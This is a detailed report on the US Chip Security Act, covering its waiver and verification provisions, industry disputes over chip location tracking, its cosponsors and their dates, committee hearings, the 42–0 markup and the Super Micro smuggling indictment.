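Under the draft, the Secretary of Commerce may first issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Such a rule could in principle restrict the sale of a foreign chip that competes with tracked American ones. If the Secretary then determines that, despite the rule, enough foreign chips are on the market to undermine the bill's goals, the Secretary may waive "any requirements of this Act", including location verification.

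The only procedural check on a waiver is a written notice, with detailed quantitative analysis, to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees at least seven days beforehand. Congress would not have to approve the waiver, and the draft sets no date for it to end. The Commerce Department could therefore lawfully waive the whole scheme if it could produce the required analysis.

Huawei would have trouble producing comparable chips in the near term. FDD Action quotes McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap would widen to seventeen times by 2027. Few buyers would accept a fifth of the computing power to avoid location checks, but some governments might, and a large order from one of them could be enough to start an argument over the checks. FDD Action lists the yearly assessment among the March provisions.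 The June 2026 revision also keeps a waiver, with 30 days' notice and tougher findings required.

### What changed again in March

The March text keeps most of the July changes, including the one-year deadline, the phrase "secured by", the list of acceptable mechanisms, the two-year study and a clause protecting chips' functionality. But the main requirement is new. Commerce must, as far as practicable, require a mechanism that gives "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern.

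The May bill required location verification itself. The March wording is about a bad outcome, and a chip's location is one kind of evidence for it. In principle, an owner could satisfy the March wording without anyone learning which city a chip is in, if there were good reason to believe it was not in China. The March text is also looser about timing. The earlier texts required the mechanism to be in place before export, so a future audit could not qualify. The March text covers any product "that is exported", so a check that begins after delivery can count.

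The reporting duty also became stronger, according to Rehman's quotations. The introduced text and the July draft required a license holder to report only after obtaining credible information that something was wrong. The March text requires Commerce to write a rule that calls for a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. The company first gets a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

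In the Johor example, the servers' replies slow to 60 ms on day 400. Under the introduced bill, the California company had to decide whether a slow reply was credible information of diversion, and it could reasonably have decided it wasn't. Under the March text, if Commerce had chosen pings, a reply too slow to rule out China would be a failure to confirm, and someone would have to fix the connection or tell BIS. Servers that never came online would also be reportable, whereas the introduced bill attached no consequence to servers that didn't respond.

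The new duty is also narrower in that it covers only tampering and diversion to destinations of concern. If the operator in Johor sold the servers to another firm in the same building, the chips would still be in Malaysia and no mechanism would have failed. The introduced bill would have required a license holder who learned of the new user to report it. FDD Action's summary refers to diversion to "restricted actors", which could cover a forbidden user in a permitted country, but the passage Rehman quotes is about destinations.

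Several smaller changes in March filled gaps in the introduced bill:

- BIS could enforce the security requirements, where the introduced bill had no penalties of its own. The Congressional Budget Office expects very few additional people or companies to be penalized.
- Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a license would have to give Commerce information when it asked. This partly closes the gap that let license-free sellers argue they had nothing to report.
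- Commerce would consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy on the first requirement. The introduced bill gave the Pentagon no part in it.

The second stage became optional. The Secretary "may" require improved mechanisms, where both earlier texts said "shall". The record of where each chip is and who uses it remained optional.

The Congressional Budget Office also expects the March text to lead BIS to deny more license applications. The sponsors' statement of purpose, by contrast, presents security mechanisms as a way to make shipments larger and faster. Both could happen if BIS used the new information to refuse risky buyers and approve the others sooner. But the refusals follow from the bill's requirements, while the faster shipments depend on Commerce choosing to offer them.

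### Whether the technology works

Three weeks before the committee vote, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, came out against the bill. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the group's president, John Neuffer, said members could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He called the features complex and costly, and warned that rushing to require them could damage trust in American chips abroad.

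The term "on-chip" fits the introduced bill better than the text the committee later adopted, under which a company that relied on audits or attestations would put nothing on its chips. The introduced bill also allowed physical measures, but it required the mechanism to implement location verification before export, and firmware was the obvious way to do that. On this point the July drafters had already given the industry much of what it wanted, yet the association opposed the bill anyway. The objection still applies to any owner that could not use an audit or attestation, or that Commerce did not allow to use one.

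"Untested" is a stronger objection than "infeasible". When Foster first proposed such a law, Reuters reported that the technology existed but was not in broad use. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes a demonstration of ping-based location on an Nvidia H100. A small team of generalist software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks from publicly available software. This is good evidence that the basic method works, so "infeasible" is hard to defend as a description of the method itself.

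It does not test whether a system can work on very large numbers of chips when some of the owners are trying to fool it, which is what the bill needs. Google's tracking does not test this either, because Google is tracking its own servers and has no reason to falsify their locations. The industry proposed instead that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory, evaluate the methods before Congress required any of them. This would have produced better evidence, but it would have delayed the requirement by the length of the evaluation, which the sponsors had no reason to expect would be short.

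The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the security case against the bill by citing the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities. The government repeatedly said the chip was secure, but in 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

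Clipper was designed to let someone else read private communications. A ping requires a chip to sign a random message and send it back, which gives nobody access to the data the chip is processing, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. It still has some merit, because attackers can probe code that answers outside requests, and a list of where the world's AI chips are would interest foreign intelligence services. Supporters reply that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. That is accurate in ordinary cases, but every version of the bill lets Commerce build such a list.

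Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, but its engineers may not share the association's doubts about chip tracking. Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who leads the House bill with Huizenga, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately conceded that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster's account of the reaction when technical safeguards came up: "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) says Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

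Foster wants the bill to pass and says Nvidia never put anything in writing. The meaning of "this" also matters. If the conversation was about the whole bill, Nvidia's answer reveals very little, since any company can arrange an audit. If it was about pings, Nvidia was contradicting its own trade association. Foster's account is best treated as a plausible report of what some Nvidia staff think, and it would be much stronger evidence with a date, a name and a description of the mechanism discussed.

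Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is better evidence. It lets customers monitor how their chips are performing across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Country-level location is roughly what the March text needs. But Fleet Intelligence is a tool for customers, and a customer who has sent servers to Shenzhen has no reason to run it honestly, or at all. The bill would add an obligation to be checked and someone to notice when a chip stops responding.

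In June 2026 six companies that sell tracking technology endorsed the bill, according to the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). They would profit if the law made exporters buy such technology, while the association's members would bear the cost. Their endorsement suggests that Commerce would find vendors, but it gives little indication of how well the products would hold up against a determined smuggler.

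The evidence supports the sponsors on feasibility and the industry on testing. Checking which country a chip is in is routine engineering when the owner cooperates. The bill is aimed at owners who are hiding something, and nobody has yet shown that the check works against them at scale.

### Whether the March text is too weak

Rehman makes the opposite criticism, that the bill's deadlines are too long and its inspections too easy to cheat. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the points are specific enough to check.

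If the president signed the March text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to impose the first requirement and write the reporting rule. The study of improvements would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce would have until the end of 2030 to require any. Under the introduced bill, signed on the same date, the first requirement would be due by 29 June 2027 and any improvements by the end of 2029. The rewrite therefore delays the first stage by about six months and the second by a year, and it lets Commerce decide not to require any improvements.

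The six-month delay is short by the standards of federal rulemaking, and Commerce may finish early, but chips exported before the requirement takes effect would mostly escape it permanently. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the H100 demonstration should in principle make it possible to locate chips already abroad, so a willing manufacturer could enable this on some of them with a software update. The bill would not require anyone to install that update.

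The extra time doesn't allow for a better method either, because the March text keeps the introduced bill's limit to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Commerce can still make good use of the year by writing clearer rules and consulting the industry. Rehman's stronger complaint is about the second stage, where changing "shall" to "may" does more harm than any deadline.

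Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in describing the audits. An operator who knows when the inspector is coming can have the right equipment in place, which is why nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe dummy servers, which suggests that the risk is real.

"Periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, however, and Commerce could require them in its rule. The auditor would not have to check every server. If a tenth of a site's servers are missing and the auditor checks 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 96 percent. If only one in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to about 26 percent, so a sample of that size would probably miss a small diversion. The auditor would also need a signed reply from each chip checked, or some equally good proof of its identity.

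Audits are also slow. If servers disappear at a random point between yearly visits, six months will pass on average before anyone looks, whereas a daily ping would fail within a day.

Relying on audits would probably also create a conflict of interest, a problem Rehman does not raise. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It expects them to write regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but does not list visiting data centers among their tasks. If audits became the usual method, private auditors would have to do nearly all of them, and the audited company or its supplier would probably be paying. This would give the auditors an obvious reason not to investigate thoroughly. The March text would be considerably stronger if it confined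 audits to air-gapped sites, or required them to be unannounced and independent.

Foster seems to regard the bill as a first step. According to Newsroom America, he intends to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced AI chips and a license check before a chip could connect. That would go well beyond the March text and come close to what the clause on kill switches was written to disclaim.

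### Whether location verification is still mandatory

FDD Action told members that the bill would require AI chips to have location verification mechanisms before export. The Congressional Budget Office described the same bill as requiring security mechanisms "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". The budget office's description is closer to the text the committee adopted, which makes Commerce require some form of verification but lets it decide that no chip has to report its location.

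The text limits that freedom by saying that the verification must be "reliable" and that Commerce must require it "to the maximum extent practicable". A rule that accepted a yearly letter from every buyer would be hard to reconcile with either condition. Supporters could also argue that the H100 demonstration and Fleet Intelligence show pings were practicable by the end of 2026, so Commerce would need a good reason to accept weaker verification at any site with an internet connection. Commerce could answer that the technique must also be "appropriate", which is for Commerce to judge.

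The June 2026 revision would give Commerce even more discretion by letting mechanisms vary by region and company and making the reporting rule optional. It would also apply a section of the 2018 statute that shields export-control decisions from most court review. If Commerce chose the weakest mechanisms on the list, members of the congressional committees that receive its reports would be best placed to object.

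## Sponsors and cosponsors in the two chambers

Each bill in Congress has one sponsor, who introduces it, and other members can add their names as cosponsors. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsored the Senate bill, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House bill. Both are Republicans, and their party holds the majority in both chambers. By the end of June 2026, Cotton's bill had 21 cosponsors and Huizenga's had 36. No one else had cosponsored the House bill by September or the Senate bill by November.

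### Cotton and Huizenga

Cotton chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee and sits on Armed Services but not on Banking, so the bill's progress in Banking depended on other senators. The printed text, *S. 1705* (U.S. Congress, 2025), names only Cotton. The first cosponsor, New Hampshire Democrat Maggie Hassan, joined twelve days later.

Senator Tom Cotton presented the bill partly as a trade measure. In *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025), from his office, he argued that better security would let the country "expand access to U.S. technology". Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, signed on in February 2026 for a different reason. In the committee's release, *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*, she described the bill as a way to keep enforcement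 officials ahead of smugglers. The release also includes Cotton's statement from the previous May, word for word. The two senators agree on little else in economic policy.

Huizenga was better placed in the House. He sits on the Foreign Affairs Committee, where he could argue for the bill and vote on it, and he chairs the subcommittee that questioned the head of BIS about export controls in June 2025.

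In a joint letter that Senator Tom Cotton's office published, the two sponsors asked the Commerce Department to start carrying out some of the bill's provisions while the bill was still pending. They conceded that "no tool is foolproof". The request was realistic because Commerce already had broad powers under the 2018 statute, but it also gave opponents an argument that no new law was needed.

### The seven original House cosponsors

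Seven members put their names to the House bill on the day Huizenga introduced it. With Huizenga, they made four Republicans and four Democrats.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had proposed such a law before Huizenga introduced one. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists Foster as "Co-Lead", a label that reflects how the work was shared. House rules recognize no such position, and the official record lists him as the first cosponsor. The bill probably carries Huizenga's name because a Democrat's bill would have had a poor chance of a markup in a Republican House.

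Foster's main contribution was technical. He is a physicist who designed chips before entering politics. In *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, he called himself "Congress' chip designer, AI programmer, and PhD physicist". That background let him discuss the industry's doubts about feasibility directly with Nvidia's representatives. He sits on the Science Committee, which had no authority over the bill, and he had no vote when Foreign Affairs took it up.

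John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, were then the chairman and senior Democrat of the select committee on China, which had published *DeepSeek Unmasked* a month earlier. Because that committee can investigate and publish reports but cannot send a bill to the House floor, they needed a partner like Huizenga, who sat on a committee that could.

The bill's House cosponsors include Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, and two of its members, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. Public evidence about the scale of smuggling was thin in May 2025, so colleagues may have given some weight to the support of members who could read the classified reporting, though they could not tell from a cosponsorship what those members had read.

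Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sits on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and has a degree in computer science. In 2024 he led the House's bipartisan task force on AI with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who joined the bill in August 2025. Of the eight members who introduced the House bill, only Huizenga and Lieu could vote on it in committee.

### Why the published counts differ

Published totals for the bill vary because some include the sponsor and some are out of date. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, listed 28 "sponsors" for the House bill in October 2025 (Huizenga and 27 cosponsors). In December 2025, it listed nine for the Senate bill (Cotton and eight cosponsors).

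By the March 2026 committee vote, the House bill had 35 cosponsors, or 36 supporters including Huizenga. Legis1, a political data service, reported after the vote that 30 lawmakers backed the bill, 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats. Those numbers match the cosponsor list between 7 November and 15 December 2025, without Huizenga. *Moolenaar* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, gave the same total on 20 November, when it was correct.

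The counts below come from the dates on which each member joined, and they leave out both sponsors.

| Date | House cosponsors | Senate cosponsors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | 7 (3 R, 4 D) | 0 |
| 31 August 2025 | 21 (11 R, 10 D) | 3 (1 R, 2 D) |
| 20 November 2025 | 30 (17 R, 13 D) | 7 (4 R, 3 D) |
| 31 December 2025 | 32 (18 R, 14 D) | 8 (5 R, 3 D) |
| 26 March 2026 | 35 (21 R, 14 D) | 10 (6 R, 4 D) |
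| 31 May 2026 | 36 (22 R, 14 D) | 15 (9 R, 6 D) |
| 30 June 2026 | 36 (22 R, 14 D) | 21 (12 R, 9 D) |

### Who joined the House bill, and when

The House companion to the U.S. Senate bill grew quickly in its first five months and slowly after that.

| Period | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Moolenaar, Crawford, LaHood | Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Gottheimer |
| June and July 2025 | Lawler (6 June), Shreve (14 July), Harrigan (23 July) | Sherman (6 June), Harder (21 July), Tokuda (23 July) |
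| August 2025 | Obernolte (5th), Fitzpatrick (12th), Carter, Dunn and Stefanik (22nd) | McClain Delaney (12th), Veasey and Carson (22nd) |
| 1 September to 3 October 2025 | Kean (8 September), Bilirakis (30 September), Self (3 October) | Cohen (8 September), Cherfilus-McCormick (30 September), Case (3 October) |
| Rest of 2025 | Fleischmann (21 October), Moran and Miller (7 November), Cline (16 December) | Landsman (16 December) |
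| 2026 | Barr (25 February), Fine (17 March), Kiggans (24 March), Bacon (12 May) | None |

A House member becomes a cosponsor when the sponsor submits the signed form on a day the House meets, which may be weeks after the member agreed. Sponsors who want a bill to look bipartisan often wait to add a cosponsor from one party until they have one from the other. Huizenga's office seems to have done this to keep the number of Republican and Democratic cosponsors even. Exactly two members joined on each of eight dates, and on seven of those dates the pair was one Republican and one Democrat, which is very unlikely to be chance.

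The pairing mostly stopped after 3 October 2025, when the list had 14 Republicans and 13 Democrats. Eight of the nine members who joined later were Republicans. Either the sponsors no longer thought balance was worth the effort, or they could not find enough willing Democrats.

The busiest period ran from 23 July to 8 September 2025, when 12 members became cosponsors. Three developments could explain the increase. The Trump administration recommended location verification for AI chips in July, and Legis1 argues that this made the bill easier for Republicans to support. The sponsors had also just drafted the softer July text, with its assurance about kill switches. Finally, the House was preparing its defense bill, to which Huizenga hoped to attach the measure, and five of the 12 joined on 22 August, shortly before he prepared that amendment. The new cosponsors included seven Republicans and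 five Democrats, which suggests that the administration's endorsement was not the main cause, although the pairing may have hidden some of its effect.

News about smuggling had less visible influence on cosponsorship. On 20 November 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment over chips that had gone to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and Moolenaar cited it the same day in calling for the bill's passage. The House bill gained no new cosponsors for almost four weeks afterward.

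Two Republicans, Randy Fine and Jennifer Kiggans, became cosponsors in the nine days before the committee vote. Only Don Bacon joined after the vote, almost seven weeks later, on 12 May. House members can cosponsor a bill only until the last committee considering it files its report, so Foreign Affairs had not yet filed its report when he joined.

### The Senate list and the defense bill

The Senate bill had eight cosponsors at the end of 2025. More than half of its eventual cosponsors joined during ten weeks in spring 2026.

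| Period | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2025 | Lummis (4 June) | Hassan (20 May), Schatz (16 June) |
| September to December 2025 | Banks (11 September), Ricketts (30 October), McCormick (4 November), Hawley (17 December) | Coons (4 November) |
| February 2026 | Cramer (26th) | Warren (12th) |
| April and May 2026 | Kennedy (27 April), Tillis (11 May), Tuberville (14 May) | Cortez Masto (13 April), Alsobrooks (21 May) |
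| June 2026 | Moody (17th), Schmitt (18th), Rick Scott (23rd) | Kelly and Slotkin (2nd), Schumer (15th) |

The surge in Senate cosponsors began on 13 April, when Cotton asked to add Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada (Congressional Record, 2026). Two and a half weeks earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version 42–0. The unanimous vote may have persuaded some senators that the bill was safe to support, but the choice of new cosponsors suggests a second cause.

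Ten of the 15 senators who had joined by late May sat on the Banking Committee: Republicans Lummis, Banks, Ricketts, McCormick, Cramer, Kennedy and Tillis, and Democrats Warren, Cortez Masto and Alsobrooks. None of the six who joined in June did, but four of them (Kelly, Slotkin, Schmitt and Rick Scott) sat on the Armed Services Committee. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, joined on 15 June, the day the Armed Services Committee sent its fiscal 2027 defense bill to the full Senate, according to the Congressional Record. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Banks's office posted a month later, said the Senate's defense package would probably include the Chip Security Act.

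The most likely explanation is that Cotton first gathered support on the committee that held the bill, then turned to senators who could help add it to another bill. The division is not exact, because Tuberville joined in May and also sits on Armed Services, as do Banks, Cramer and Warren. But the timing fits, as does the lack of later cosponsors, since they are of little use to a sponsor once the bill's text is being negotiated for a larger package.

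### What a long list can and cannot do

By mid-2026, 37 of the House's 435 members (8.5 percent) had sponsored or cosponsored the Chip Security Act, including about one in ten Republicans and one in fifteen Democrats. In the Senate, 22 of 100 members had done so, including about a quarter of Republicans and a fifth of Democrats.

These percentages are a poor estimate of how many members would vote yes, because most members never cosponsor most of the bills they support. Most of the 42 Foreign Affairs members who voted for the House bill had not cosponsored it. By 24 November 2026, Talking Points Memo was reporting in *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* that tighter chip controls might command a veto-proof majority, or two-thirds of each chamber. Two-thirds is about three times the share of senators who had signed on to the bill, but the article's judgment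 was about tighter chip controls in general, and nobody had counted votes on this bill.

Cosponsoring a bill also does not commit a member to vote for it, especially after a committee has rewritten it. Everyone who had cosponsored the House bill by 24 March 2026 had signed on to the stricter introduced text, and they remained listed as cosponsors when the committee replaced that text two days later.

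Cosponsors also have no control over the agenda, which committee chairs and majority leaders control. The House makes one partial exception, a special calendar for bills that have at least 290 cosponsors and are still waiting in committee. The Chip Security Act was more than 250 cosponsors short of that threshold.

The House committee acted when about 8 percent of House members had signed on to the bill. The Senate bill eventually attracted 22 percent of senators but still had no markup. Its supporters included ten of the 24 members of the Banking Committee and a majority of that committee's Republicans.

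The list of cosponsors was more useful to negotiators on the defense bill, as evidence that the measure would not divide the parties. Hawley, Warren and the Democratic leader had all signed on to it, so including it was unlikely to lose them votes.

None of the four committee chairs with the most say over whether the bill could advance or be attached to the defense bill cosponsored it. They were Brian Mast of House Foreign Affairs, Tim Scott of Senate Banking, and Mike Rogers and Roger Wicker of the House and Senate Armed Services committees. This need not mean they opposed it, since chairs often don't cosponsor bills they may have to negotiate. Tim Scott of South Carolina (not to be confused with Rick Scott of Florida, a cosponsor) gave no sign of support for the chip bills until 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire. His endorsement then probably did more for the bill's chances than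 any of the 21 signatures.

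## The House Foreign Affairs Committee and its 42–0 vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee received H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025 and approved it on 26 March 2026, 315 days later. House members discussed chip smuggling at several hearings in between. There appears to have been no hearing on the bill itself, where chip companies and engineers could have argued over its text in public.

### Hearings that touched on the bill

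| Date | Panel | Subject | Witnesses | Place of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Foreign Affairs subcommittee on South and Central Asia | BIS budget for fiscal 2026 | Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | Huizenga raised smuggling but not the bill in his opening statement |
| 25 June 2025 | Select committee on China | American leadership in AI | Thomas Mahnken, Mark Beall, Jack Clark | Moolenaar and Beall promoted it |
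| 20 November 2025 | Foreign Affairs subcommittee on South and Central Asia | Loopholes in controls on chipmaking tools | Dean Ball, Chris McGuire, Kevin Wolf | Not the subject |
| 24 February 2026 | Foreign Affairs subcommittee on South and Central Asia | Export enforcement | David Peters, head of enforcement at BIS | Huizenga promoted it |

Despite its name, Huizenga's subcommittee on South and Central Asia oversees BIS. In his opening statement at the first hearing, four weeks after he introduced the bill, he backed a request for a 133 percent increase in enforcement funding and listed chip smuggling among the ways China gets American technology (*South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement*, 2025).

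The select committee's hearing two weeks later, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians" in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), dealt more directly with the bill. Moolenaar promoted the bill in his opening statement, according to Nimitz Tech's summary. Beall, who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, urged Congress to pass it along with the Remote Access Security Act, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025). The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved that second bill, on foreign use of American chips through cloud services, that April.

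Beall also distinguished overseas data centers under American control from those under local control, which he said would need careful scrutiny. Three weeks later, the July substitute made a similar distinction by letting American companies certify their own chips, though nothing shows that the idea came from him. The other two witnesses spoke about export controls in general. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wanted more technical staff at the Commerce Department to design the rules and monitor compliance. Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, warned that controls alone would not be enough as Chinese companies improved.

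The November hearing, listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), was about chipmaking machines, which the bill does not cover.

The hearing on 24 February 2026 did the most to prepare for the markup. The night before, Reuters had reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. Huizenga opened with that story and offered his bill as an answer, saying that with it "DeepSeek can never again use the black market" to get the chips it needs. His office published the claim without softening it in *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). The claim goes well beyond the bill's statement of purpose, which says only that security mechanisms may help detect smuggling. It is also hard to reconcile with the letter in which he and Cotton had conceded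 that no tool is foolproof.

One of Huizenga's examples was also a poor match for the bill. He said Huawei had smuggled enough components from TSMC in 2024 to make the equivalent of 1.5 million of its most advanced AI chips, and that the government learned of it only because a technology blog told BIS. Because those components went into Huawei's own products, a location check in the firmware of an Nvidia server would not have found them.

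Peters, the only witness, said, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," according to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency. He did not ask for location checks. In his written testimony, Peters (2026) requested more resources and higher fines, but did not mention the bill or any way of tracking chips. The maximum civil fine under the 2018 statute was about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal sale, whichever was higher. At the hearing, Peters suggested that fines might start at four times the value.

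The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, focused more on the people who would have to act on any information. In *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), she said BIS had only 11 export control officers checking end users abroad. She also accused the administration of effectively shutting down many of the technical advisory committees through which BIS consults industry. Under the bill, Commerce would have to choose among security mechanisms and would need technical advice to choose well.

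Congress had just raised the BIS budget by 23 percent, though the administration had requested 77 percent. On 22 April 2026, four weeks after approving the chip bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up several of the February requests. It approved higher civil penalties by 44–0 and more officers abroad by 41–3, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). These bills are separate from the Chip Security Act but matter to it, because a failed ping is of little use if nobody is free to investigate it.

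Nobody from Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud company testified at any of the four hearings, and neither did an engineer who had built a location system. The committee received the industry's objections in writing and in private meetings. Members voted without publicly questioning the two sides on whether the checks would work.

### Ten months between referral and markup

Mast never gave a public reason for the wait, but the most likely one is that the text was not ready. The sponsors were rewriting it by July 2025, when trade associations asked the committee to consider other approaches before voting. Huizenga later credited industry feedback and "technical assistance" from the administration. Such assistance usually means that agency lawyers and specialists comment on drafts, which takes time and doesn't commit the agency to support the result.

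The sponsors also had another route. In late summer 2025, Huizenga prepared the bill as an amendment to that year's defense bill, and he had less need of a committee vote while that was pending. In an undated item, *Mast mulls Syria sanctions repeal*, Punchbowl News wrote that the committee would "likely have to defer" the bill for a while. The item probably predates December 2025, when Congress repealed the Syria sanctions. The defense bill became law that month without the Chip Security Act, which left committee action as the obvious next step.

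Roll Call (2026) reported that even then the committee first approved another bill, Mast's own AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China, on 21 January 2026, despite opposition from a prominent figure in the White House. That vote makes it less likely that Mast was holding back the Chip Security Act out of deference to the administration, since Huizenga's bill was the milder of the two.

The last few weeks before the markup are harder to explain. On 3 March, FDD Action told its supporters that the committee was scheduled to mark up the bill "when it meets next". The markup came 23 days later. If the committee held no other markup in between, it did not postpone the bill, and FDD Action had announced the markup early.

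If there was a postponement, a late rewrite of the bill is not an obvious cause. FDD Action's second alert, sent on 25 March, lists the bill's provisions in the same words as the first, though the list is too general to rule out smaller changes in the bill's wording. The Semiconductor Industry Association announced its opposition during those weeks, so the sponsors may have needed some time to reassure members, but no one involved has said so.

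### The markup

The committee met in the Rayburn House Office Building on Thursday 26 March to consider 20 measures. They included a resolution on China's treatment of Japan, a bill to put the American flag on foreign aid and another to abolish the United States African Development Foundation. The last produced some of the sharper debate, according to *Markup on Various Measures* (2026), a summary from Govly, a government-contracting service.

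Members adopted the substitute for the chip bill that allows audits and attestations as well as pings. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026) lists H.R. 3447 among 11 measures that the committee ordered reported "as amended"; the committee ordered nine others reported unchanged. Neither the Record nor the published docket shows any further amendment to the chip bill. The amendments Govly mentions mainly concerned foreign aid and the agencies that deliver it.

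Mast argued for the bill on military grounds. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he said AI chips were shaping the battlefields in Iran, Russia and Ukraine and decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. "If we're going to export advanced AI chips", he said, the country needed confidence that they would not reach the Chinese military. This was a careful position for someone who had written a bill to restrict chip sales to China, because members who thought the administration was selling too many chips, or too few, could still agree that the chips should stay where the buyer said they would be.

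Huizenga said the bill would scale up the best existing security practices, encourage new technology, and carry out recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan. In the same release, Moolenaar, who does not sit on the committee, praised the bill for "implementing location verification", words the committee had just removed from the main requirement.

The release quotes no Democrats. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks of New York, had joined Mast in a 9 February letter pledging support for stronger controls on chipmaking tools, and Legis1 (2026) took this as a sign that the chip bill would pass easily. But the letter covered different products, so it is weak evidence of Meeks's views on tracking chips. Kamlager-Dove's February statement gives a better idea of how a Democrat could support the bill while attacking the administration's policy. She complained that it was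 hard to ask allies to guard against China's use of AI while Trump sold "potentially hundreds of thousands" of advanced chips there.

### A voice vote and a recorded vote

At 4:14 that afternoon, Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the committee had approved the bill by voice vote. But Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026) lists a recorded vote of 42–0, and Huizenga's office announced the same count in *UNANIMOUS*.

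Both accounts are probably right, because House committees often vote on a bill twice. The chair first asks members to call out "aye" or "no" and announces which side has won. If a member then asks for a recorded vote, that vote decides the result, but the chair can postpone it and go on to the next bill. The clerk later calls the roll on all the postponed bills in turn, so members don't have to wait in the room all day.

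Govly's summary fits this sequence because it describes favorable votes on all the measures, with recorded votes postponed. The committee worked the same way in April. A second Govly summary describes motions agreed to by voice vote that day, with roll calls postponed, and the committee's official list gives a recorded tally for each of the 22 bills. Bloomberg's reporter most likely described the first stage of the March vote.

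Unanimous votes are common on the Foreign Affairs Committee, including on export controls. Congress Docket lists 14 recorded votes from the day of the 42–0 vote, and seven had no opposition. In April, ten of 22 bills passed with no votes against. Unanimity still sets the Chip Security Act apart from the other two chip measures in the 2026 defense package, AI Overwatch and the MATCH Act, which drew two and eight votes against, respectively.

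The chip bill also had the lowest turnout of the 14 measures. On several others 46 members voted, so at least four members who took part in the session did not vote yes or no on this one. The tally does not show whether they were out of the room or preferred not to take a side.

### The Super Micro indictment

A week before the markup, on 19 March, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed what was then the largest public case of alleged AI chip smuggling. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to send American servers to China. The prosecutors did not name the server maker, but Fortune (2026) identified it as Super Micro, a California company that Liaw had co-founded. Chang ran its Taiwan office, and prosecutors described Sun as an outside broker and "fixer". Fortune noted that nobody had accused the company of wrongdoing.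 Liaw left Super Micro's board within a day, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026).

Each man faces three counts, for conspiring to violate the 2018 export-control statute, to smuggle goods out of the United States, and to defraud the government. The export-control count carries up to 20 years in prison. Authorities arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive. The defendants are presumed innocent.

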